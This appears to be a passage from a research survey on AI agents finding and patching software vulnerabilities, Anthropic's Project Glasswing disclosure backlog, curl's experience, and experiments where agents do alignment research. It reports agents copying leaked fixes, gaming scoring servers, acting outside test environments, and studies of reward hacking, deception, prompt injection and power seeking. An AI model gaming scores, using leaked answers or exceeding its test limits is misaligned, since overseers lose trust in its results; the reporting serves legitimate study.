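People write incomplete fixes too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists cases in the widely used Python packages PyYAML, Pillow and Django where an incomplete fix led to a further vulnerability. Neither Team Atlanta nor Le and colleagues gave human engineers the same flaws under the same conditions, so we cannot tell from the agents' error rates whether agents are worse than people.

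Writing a patch now costs very little compared with checking it. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* gives an average of $2.11 to $2.81 per attempt, excluding the cost of confirming that the patch works. If about one attempt in four succeeds, a clean fix costs roughly $8 to $11 in attempts, and someone still has to work out which attempt succeeded. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) cites 16 minutes of human review per patch. At that rate, reviewing four patches would take over an hour, and probably longer for flaws as complex as those in the 1Password paper. Zhang and colleagues spent a person-week checking each comparison agent's patches. For a team that already knows about its flaws, the scarce people would then be those who can tell a correct patch from one that only looks correct.

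### How the set-up changes the score

Some of the differences between these tests come from what information the agent is given. Le and colleagues ran the same model with and without instructions for building and testing each project. In C/C++, where every project is built and tested differently, the instructions raised the share of crashes stopped from 72% to 92%, but the share passing the developers' tests, a stricter measure, rose only from 28% to 36%. In Go, showing the agent readable code that triggered the flaw raised the share of crashes stopped from 69% to 95%, but the share passing the developers' tests only from 42% to 48%.

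Agents can also look up a fix instead of working it out. In separate trials, Le and colleagues saw one agent find the published fix on the web, another copy a similar fix from the project's history, and a third open a folder that contained the official patch. Several of the 13 existing test sets they surveyed left the project's full history in place. Even without such leaks, a model's training data may include the fix for an old public flaw.

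Some mistakes in the set-up make agents look worse than they are. In one trial, a correct patch failed because the agent had added tests to a file that the scoring software also had to change. Le and colleagues report that this kind of clash could affect as many as 32% of cases in a run. The independent project *cve bench* tried five models on 20 real flaws. Correcting errors in the project's own tests raised each model's score by three to seven points, but the best model still solved only half the flaws. Developers' tests can also be too narrow, and may reject a reasonable patch because it takes a different approach. A lead of a few points on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of which model to trust.

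### Whether AI-written code is secure to begin with

If developers use the same models to write new software, those models may add flaws as well as remove them. There is less evidence on this, and it is older. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) examined AI-written patches for SWE-bench, a collection of mostly non-security problems reported in open-source projects. A model working alone introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the human developers had, according to a copy of the paper titled *Are LLM Patches Secure*. Agents also introduced many, especially when they had more freedom to decide what to do. New flaws were more likely when a patch touched many files or added a lot of code, and when the problem report did not explain what the program should do.

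The ninefold difference comes from models more than a year old, so it is a poor estimate for current ones. The 1Password study is more recent, but its 53.9% counts both patches that added a flaw and patches that failed to remove one. It also tested repairs to existing programs, and the results may not predict how secure a new program would be.

### Unfamiliar code, unclear requirements and consent

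Researchers have to prepare a program before they can test an agent on it, and this removes some of the difficulty. Le and colleagues used only projects they could build and test in under half an hour, and they acknowledge that their sample probably favours well-maintained software. DARPA's organisers excluded five challenge projects from scoring because they lacked the small programs that feed inputs to the code for fuzzing. A security engineer may instead face an old, undocumented in-house system, with no crash log to help locate the fault.

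Requirements are also clearer in a controlled test. The agent gets a description of the flaw, and the researchers already have some standard for a correct repair. In the PHP example, an engineer without the developers' test would first have to find out which mixtures of types the function should accept. At a company, the answer may depend on undocumented behaviour that customers rely on, and a patch that breaks that behaviour could do more immediate harm than the flaw.

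Researchers can also experiment on their own copy of a program, but testing or repairing a running system requires its owner's consent. Consent matters even more because some agents have acted outside their test environments, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which came third in DARPA's final, told Cybersecurity Dive that permission had been the biggest limitation so far. Some infrastructure operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, others thought their own security staff were sufficient, and some wanted the help but could not get it approved. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators.

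## Field records of AI-found vulnerabilities and the human work they create

A flaw that an agent finds in real software stays open until people check it, report it, repair it and install the repair. The largest public record of what happens to such findings comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to search important software with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had models of similar ability. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had recorded 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629 of those flaws.

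Those patches cover 12% of the reports and less than 2% of the candidates. The second figure means little because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. If all those reviews took place after the April launch, the firms reviewed about 210 candidates a week. At that pace, the rest would take almost three years, even if Claude found nothing more.

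### Who took part, and what Anthropic stood to gain

About 50 organisations joined at first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. These partners ran the model on their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

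The partners' results are impressive but hard to check. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's number is the most useful because it counts vulnerabilities that were fixed. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand were fixed, and it keeps the details private until users have installed the patches.

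Anthropic has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells a code scanner to businesses, and the product page, *Claude Security*, advertises an earlier search that found over 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The June expansion followed a $65 billion funding round and a confidential filing to sell shares to the public (RTTNews, *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries*, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the findings but thought there was "something fishy" about data with so few patches. He also objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details.

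Anthropic partly addresses that objection with a public ledger. For each listed finding, it publishes a hash, which is a code calculated from the full description. Any change to the description would produce a different hash. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic releases the description, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic already had the finding when it published the hash. Outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw was important, and on 2 November the ledger had only 7,349 entries for the 37,966 candidates.

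### From candidate to patch

The May update followed the most serious open-source findings in more detail than the later dashboard does.

| Step, as of 22 May 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of all candidates |
| Those that people had assessed | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 | 90.6% of the 1,752 |
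| Real flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of the 1,752 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Not a subset of the 1,094 |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of the 530 |

The model was better at recognising real flaws than at judging how serious they were. Reviewers lowered the severity rating of almost a third of the real flaws. Anthropic used the 62.4% rate to estimate that the 6,202 candidates would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This estimate assumes that the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones.

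The 530 reported flaws come from a partly different set. They include 175 that Anthropic passed on without review because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and the model alone estimated the severity of these. Anthropic had therefore reported only about 355 serious flaws after a human check. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones, so much of the delay came before any maintainer had seen a report.

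One of Anthropic's three explanations for the low number of patches was that it was too early to expect more, since maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw. That explanation has weakened with time. In May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches, or 6%, according to totals copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November, those reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that group, 61% of the group would still have been unpatched, although some of the 1,596 may since have turned out to be duplicates.

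Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory and Anthropic then has to look for the fix itself. This is plausible, and outside counts also depend heavily on what they include. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, Garrity (2026), an analyst at the security company VulnCheck, put the number of fixes at only 217. He counted ledger entries marked as fixed, whereas the dashboard for the same date has 629 patches. He had also traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes he criticised.

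The remaining explanation was that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet, such as those in reports that have gone unopened for five months, so it makes repair look faster than it is.

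### Why companies patched faster than volunteers

Companies that used Claude Security on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, about 700 a week. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers patched about 23 of Anthropic's reported findings a week between May and November.

Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to who owns the code. A company can assign a paid engineer to the flaw, ask the people who wrote the program what it should do, and release the fix without negotiating with outsiders. An open-source maintainer gets a report from a stranger, often handles it unpaid, and must keep it secret while preparing a release that thousands of other products may depend on. Some important projects have nobody to do this work.

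The comparison probably exaggerates the companies' advantage. Anthropic did not publish how many companies took part, how serious their flaws were, how many other findings they left unrepaired, or how many patches were correct. In the laboratory tests, many patches only looked correct. Still, most of the companies' advantage seems to come from staff and authority, since they used the weaker model.

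Other companies have offered to supply the missing labour. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) describes Project Lightwell, in which Red Hat and IBM plan to use $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. Chainguard, a software supply-chain company, committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to become a maintainer of last resort for neglected projects. These are promises from companies with services to sell. If they keep them, easier discovery of flaws will have increased the demand for people who can repair software.

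### How the backlog grows

If maintainers receive *d* confirmed flaws a week and patch *r*, the backlog grows by *d* − *r* a week. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they receive 10 a week and patch 9, so the backlog grows by one. If AI then raises the flaws received tenfold, to 100, and the patches threefold, to 27, the backlog grows by 73 a week and is about 1,900 flaws longer after 26 weeks.

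The software may still be getting safer during those 26 weeks. Maintainers are removing three times as many flaws as before, and most of the flaws on the list were in the code before anyone knew about them, although more people now know where they are.

Suppose the search then runs out of old flaws and findings fall back to 10 a week. Maintainers who still patch 27 a week will shrink the backlog by 17 a week and need more than two years to clear it. If AI had let them patch 60 a week from the start, the backlog would have reached only 1,040, and they would clear it in about five months. In this example, roughly doubling the speed of repair makes the clean-up more than five times as fast, because the backlog starts smaller and shrinks faster.

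According to Anthropic's totals, the number of reported findings rose by about 149 a week from 22 May to 2 November, and the number of patches by about 23. Unpatched reports therefore increased from 1,499 to 4,458. The backlog of necessary repairs grew more slowly, because the reports include unreviewed findings, some of them false or too minor to fix, and because Anthropic probably did not count some patches.

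Anthropic could report more flaws only by finding more reviewers or by skipping the review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes an October statement in which the company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for every finding. The November dashboard lists only 3,225 such reports, after Anthropic removed duplicates of its own findings and some reports it had withdrawn. If the two figures count the same thing, at least a third of the unverified reports were duplicates or were withdrawn.

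Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and emails them the results without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers checked 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates of known issues or other findings, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, thought Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A report with a working exploit was especially helpful because an engineer could confirm it at once.

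Anthropic recommends the service for teams that can already keep up with serious reports. Many of the projects with the longest backlogs would not meet that condition.

### What the reports are like for maintainers

The data-transfer program curl, which has a small core team, has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has documented in unusual detail how AI has affected its security work.

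During 2025 curl received so many worthless AI-written reports that on 1 February 2026 it closed its bug bounty, which had paid outsiders for finding flaws. It reopened a reporting channel on the HackerOne platform in March. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by then the worthless reports had almost disappeared, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Ending the payments may have put off people who submitted reports without checking them, but the models also improved over the same period, so the two causes are hard to separate. AISLE, a company whose AI scanner curl now uses, argues that mass use of AI had lowered the quality of the typical report even as the best ones improved.

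Better reports created more work, because maintainers could not dismiss them quickly. In a post quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026), Stenberg counted more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was working more than ever, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

The maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg recounts, in a post collected with Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, that they felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation. He knew of no resulting attack but said it was too early to be sure. Paying customers kept their access to the team during the break, but no company bought a support contract to get that cover.

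Curl continued to receive a large number of reports in the autumn. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and repair them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. He accepted the risk because the maintainers were near the limit of their capacity and more than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity.

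In November, curl tried OSS Scanner and received 45 reports of vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

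These results are more consistent with Anthropic's 94.2% than they look. In 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, the scanner had found a real problem, but curl's maintainers considered only 11% to be vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its standard for low-severity flaws, which lowered that share. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so the result is weak evidence about its more serious findings. Even so, maintainers can have most of the judging left to do when a high share of findings are "real".

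That judgement is hard to delegate because it requires knowing how people use curl and what the project has promised them, which a general security expert would have to learn first. Many of the reports involved strange combinations of options that no user had ever tried, and someone had to decide whether the bug could harm a real application. Stenberg finds models bad at distinguishing vulnerabilities from other bugs, though he adds that human reporters are bad at it too. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he published the results.

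A search that finds little is also weak evidence that a program is free of flaws. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that Mythos Preview found a single vulnerability when someone ran it on curl in the spring. A few weeks later, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and found 22 issues. The maintainers had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by the time of Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. But in the week after that review, curl's list of confirmed flaws awaiting publication grew from 13 to 18, and by November the project had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026. Different people and tools kept finding flaws that earlier searches had missed.

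### Whether defenders gain on balance

A flaw on a private list harms nobody until attackers find it on their own or learn of it from a leak or a patch. The danger of a backlog therefore depends on how many attackers can find flaws as well as defenders can. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, expected attackers to benefit disproportionately in the near term because organisations had not designed their patching to handle so many flaws, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

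The roughly 1,650 duplicates that Garrity counted in Anthropic's ledger provide almost no evidence that outsiders are finding the same flaws, because Anthropic uses the label for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug. Garrity took them as a sign that findings had waited so long that someone else discovered the same flaws first. The 11 duplicates in the OSS Scanner trial are slightly better evidence, since some of them repeated issues that were already known.

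Fixing a flaw can also temporarily help attackers, because the code change shows where it was. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces new flaws, people feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fix. Those people report what they find, but an attacker could use the same method against anyone who hasn't yet updated. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat told TechTarget that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability.

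Sometimes a company does not know how to update vulnerable software. A large American power infrastructure company asked Stenberg to replace an old copy of curl's library that its scanner had identified as vulnerable. He could not do it safely, because an unknown application had installed the file and only whoever built that application could supply a compatible replacement. The flaws were public and curl had already fixed them, but the company first had to find out which program was using the file.

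There is less evidence of harm so far than these risks might suggest. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 vulnerabilities whose records Garrity traced to Anthropic. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read the site's database. Garrity takes the low number as evidence that most of the findings are of little use to attackers. But defenders may have patched the important ones in time, or attacks may have gone unnoticed. His sample also leaves out almost all the unpatched findings, which would matter most if attackers found them.

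Hellekson also told TechTarget that, by some measures, attackers now exploit flaws on average seven days before anyone else knows they exist. Averages like this usually cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they don't describe the typical flaw. For those exploited flaws, faster patching would come too late to stop the first attack, but an agent that found them before the attackers did could prevent it.

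During the transition, the organisations that benefit are probably those that own their code and can update every copy quickly. A browser maker that fixes 271 flaws and sends the new version to its users is clearly safer. A hospital that runs an old product from a supplier with no spare engineers may be worse off, because attackers get better tools before the hospital gets a patch. For the volunteer projects in between, much depends on whether the promised engineers and money arrive before similar models are widely available.

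In the long run, defenders have the advantage of seeing their code first. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to check software before release, when flaws are easy to fix and users don't have to install a patch. If such checks become routine, attackers will have to find flaws that the same or better models missed. Anthropic hopes this will give defenders a permanent advantage, but that will happen only if developers and their agents add flaws more slowly than the checks remove them. With 81 vulnerabilities found in under a year, curl shows no sign of running out of old flaws.

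AI could also replace old code instead of repairing it. Anthropic suggests rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, and agents have converted curl from C to one such language, Rust, for a claimed $8,600. Stenberg calculated that a language like Rust would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026. While the agents were working, curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs in the original, and the copy did not get those fixes, so the new version would need its own maintainers.

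## Controlled experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on an open problem in alignment research: how to train a strong model when the only available supervisor is a weaker one. On a scale where 1 is the best result the strong model could reach, the agents scored 0.97 in five days, while two human researchers had scored 0.23 in seven days. Wen and Qiu's team chose this problem because software could score every attempt, much as it can check whether a security agent's input crashes a program.

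### A weak teacher and a strong student

OpenAI's Superalignment plan was a response to the problem that people may be unable to supervise models much smarter than themselves. Wen and colleagues imitated this problem with two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) and a student with four billion. In the main task, the teacher labelled which of two chatbot replies was better, sometimes wrongly, and the student trained on those labels. A student that only copied its teacher would repeat the teacher's mistakes, so a good method has to draw on what the student has already learned.

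The score is called "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's accuracy. The strong ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 75% has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. With these invented numbers, the humans' 0.23 would correspond to an accuracy of 64.6% and the agents' 0.97 to 79.4%. A student that ends up worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

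The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models, and it sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents read one another's findings on a shared forum. Together they worked for 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including computing costs.

One of their methods estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, based on the teacher's confidence and whether the student's guess before training agrees. It then trains the student on corrected labels, and it scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, and spent far less time understanding and checking them than they would have needed to come up with them.

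The human score fairly reflects how well published methods worked, but it is a poor estimate of what people could have achieved with the same freedom as the agents. The two researchers spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents started with working versions of those methods and could invent new ones.

The 0.97 is probably also a little too high, because the agents could submit predictions without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted, though Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified those entries.

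### How the April methods did elsewhere

A better test is whether a method still works on data that played no part in choosing it. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging whether maths answers were correct and whether code was correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, where it still did twice as well as the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in maths but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

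The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it was the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems never to have been tested on the production system.

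The label-correcting method needs the student to have clear preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of doing so. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence against the whole approach, but it fits the mixed results in coding. The agents had been good at finding methods that worked for a particular pair of models and dataset.

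### A3, a more scripted agent

The weak teacher stood in for a future problem, but a month earlier, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had used agents on failures that current models already show. A3 starts from one example of bad behaviour and guesses what kinds of request trigger it. It writes many such requests, along with harmless ones that look similar, and trains the model on both, mixed with ordinary training data. It then adjusts the mixture over repeated attempts. It includes the harmless requests because a model can easily become "safe" by refusing too much.

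A3 cut one seven-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) from 68% to 42% on an outside benchmark. It also raised the model's score for political neutrality from 46% to 70%, while scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. A3 did less well on a Llama model that easily lost its general abilities. The agent devoted 85% of the training to ordinary data to protect those abilities, and the sycophancy rate fell by little more than two points.

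A3 is close to what Hobbhahn calls pipeline automation, because people had fixed the order of the steps and the type of training. In the next experiment, the agents chose the training method.

### The August study

Chen and colleagues picked ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks and ran a separate search for a remedy for each. For each failure, they trained a small open model, of two to seven billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

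Before the search began, four agents read the research literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a ranking of all the methods tried so far, chose an idea and wrote a short paper describing it. It could not change the paper later, so it could not invent a justification after seeing the result. A monitoring model checked the code against the paper and the rules. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.

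The rules barred the agents from training the small model on benchmark questions or having it imitate a stronger model. Without the second rule, an agent could have scored well by having the small model copy Claude's answers, and the score would not have measured the agent's research.

The tests fell into three groups. The agents tried to raise their score on three to five benchmarks per failure, knowing the benchmarks' names but never seeing the test questions. One further benchmark was hidden from them entirely, in files that their programs had no permission to read. Three capability tests checked that the model could still answer academic questions, solve school mathematics problems and follow precise instructions, such as how to format a reply.

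### The closed fraction and its geometric mean

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the closed fraction, the share of the distance to a perfect score that training had covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model behaves well in 40% of test cases before training and 85% afterwards, the closed fraction is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75. The formula resembles the one for performance gap recovered (PGR), but its ceiling is a perfect score, which a small model may be unable to reach. Research that achieves a closed fraction of 0.4 is therefore not necessarily worse than research that achieves a PGR of 0.9.

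The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each benchmark. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. An agent therefore could not get a good score by solving the easy part of a problem and ignoring the rest. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is zero. If it closes 0.1 of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is about 0.43.

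When the researchers let agents work on only one benchmark, the resulting methods did not carry over to other tests of the same failure.

### What the agents achieved

The agents found a method that improved the score for every failure. The figures below come from Anthropic's copy of the paper. The last column gives the best of the ideas that human researchers submitted for seven of the failures.

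| Failure | What the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed, best agent method | Gap closed, best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what the model otherwise treats as false | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 15% |
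| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes about them | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% | No ideas |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert action to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% | No ideas |
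| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% | No ideas |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

The scores in the human column do not account for the capability check. Some of the human ideas, including the only one for power seeking, failed that check and so officially scored zero.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, which the agents had not worked on. The methods also worked when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. This is better evidence of generality than the April experiment offered, although the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters. In a further trial, agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together.

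The researchers also ran Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents situations likely to draw out bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Petri is the cleanest of these tests because Chen and colleagues didn't use its results to select methods, whereas they had used the hidden benchmark to pick which leading method to carry forward. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and graded the audits, so they could have missed a weakness that Claude models share.

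### The comparison with human researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 in total. The researchers implemented each idea, trained the model three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method outscored the human ideas on all seven failures. The team of agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

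But the humans never saw a score. An agent whose method failed on one benchmark could find out why and try again an hour later, while a researcher whose idea had the same fault got zero. This was a severe handicap because the geometric mean gives zero to an idea that fails to improve even one benchmark. If an untested idea has an independent 80% chance of improving each of four benchmarks, it improves all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and scores zero otherwise. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and a few rounds of testing might have fixed some of them.

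Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. If, for example, all 150 methods truly closed 50% of the gap and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 58% on average. An error of that size could explain part of the agents' 14-point lead on deception or sycophancy, but it could not explain their 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

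Anthropic's announcement made the gap between agents and humans look wider than it was. Its chart for deception shows 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans, but the agents' figure is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the humans' figure is the average of all six of their ideas. Comparing the best of each gives 82% for the agents and 68% for the humans.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give its own honest answer even when a user pressured it, and they differed mainly in the refinements. That suggests the agents did better because they made many attempts at a good idea, rather than because they had a better one. A person with a graphics processor and two more days might have reduced their advantage, but only at a much higher price.

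Anthropic puts the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, which covers only the use of the language model, and paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours each would cost about $130, while a single human idea could cost up to $1,200. At the April rate of $22 an hour, which included computing, the agents would cost about $700. Both estimates leave out the pay of the people who built the tests and the computing needed to try out the human ideas.

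### Whether a human should choose the direction

Chen and colleagues also tested a small part of the claim, made by Africa and others, that senior researchers will stay valuable for their taste. They started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas, and told the agents to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas did not help either.

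In the April experiment, giving agents different starting points helped a great deal. Agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline. The April starting points were deliberately vague, such as a suggestion to try reweighting the data. In August, the human ideas were detailed, and all the agents began with a literature survey, which may have helped in the same way as April's starting points. Wen and colleagues also reported that agents did worse with a prepared list of specific ideas, though that list came from Claude.

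The result does not show that the agents could do without human ideas, because 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on a single published technique, and 95% of those for power seeking used one family of training methods. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the closed share fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the shared forum cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each of these was a single run, and the two unaltered runs differ by six points, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little. For well-studied failures, earlier researchers had already published enough good ideas for an agent to refine. The experiment provides little evidence about problems with little published research, where a new direction might be worth much more.

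An AI judge found neither the human ideas nor the winning agent methods especially original. It gave the agent methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas 36 and 41. When the researchers made agents discard any method that the judge found too familiar, the scores rose to 64 and 66. In the Petri audit, the more novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Originality, which may be part of what people mean by research taste, therefore didn't consistently improve results here.

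### What the capability check let through

A safety method is less useful if it damages the model in other ways. The capability check rejected a method only when the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 questions, such an interval typically extends about six points either side of the score, so a trained model can score about 12 points lower than the untrained one and still pass. Anthropic's version of the paper confirms that the check allows drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

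Instruction-following scores fell whichever of the ten failures a model was trained against. The drop was 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. Mathematics scores also fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking, the failure with the highest safety score. General knowledge scores mostly held up.

The researchers point out that any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten results dropped. If training had no real effect on instruction-following and the results were independent, that would happen in about one in a thousand experiments. The results are not fully independent, because several failures share the same starting model, but the agents' methods very probably made the models worse at following instructions. A stricter check, comparing each model's answers to the same question before and after training, would reveal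 smaller losses. The agents would then have had to look for methods that avoided those losses, and might have closed less of the safety gap.

Chen and colleagues qualified the paper's claims after its first publication. The title was originally *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but now limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The abstract describes general capability as "largely" preserved, a qualification missing from Anthropic's first copy, and calls the human methods "one-shot". Chen and colleagues also removed a statement that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, and now refer to benchmarks specified in advance. The main numbers are the same in both versions. Anthropic's announcement claimed that the methods improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", which the instruction-following results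 do not support.

### The work that people did beforehand

The earlier description of the benchmark as objective left out a good deal of human judgement. People decided which ten failures to study, which behaviour counted as each failure and which benchmarks measured it. They accepted a benchmark only after reading about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to make sure that the answer key was right and that the test drew out the intended behaviour. They also had to find several sufficiently different benchmarks, because agents working on a single one produced methods that did not generalise. In terms of the stages of safety research described earlier, people built the measure, and the agents came up with methods and ran the experiments.

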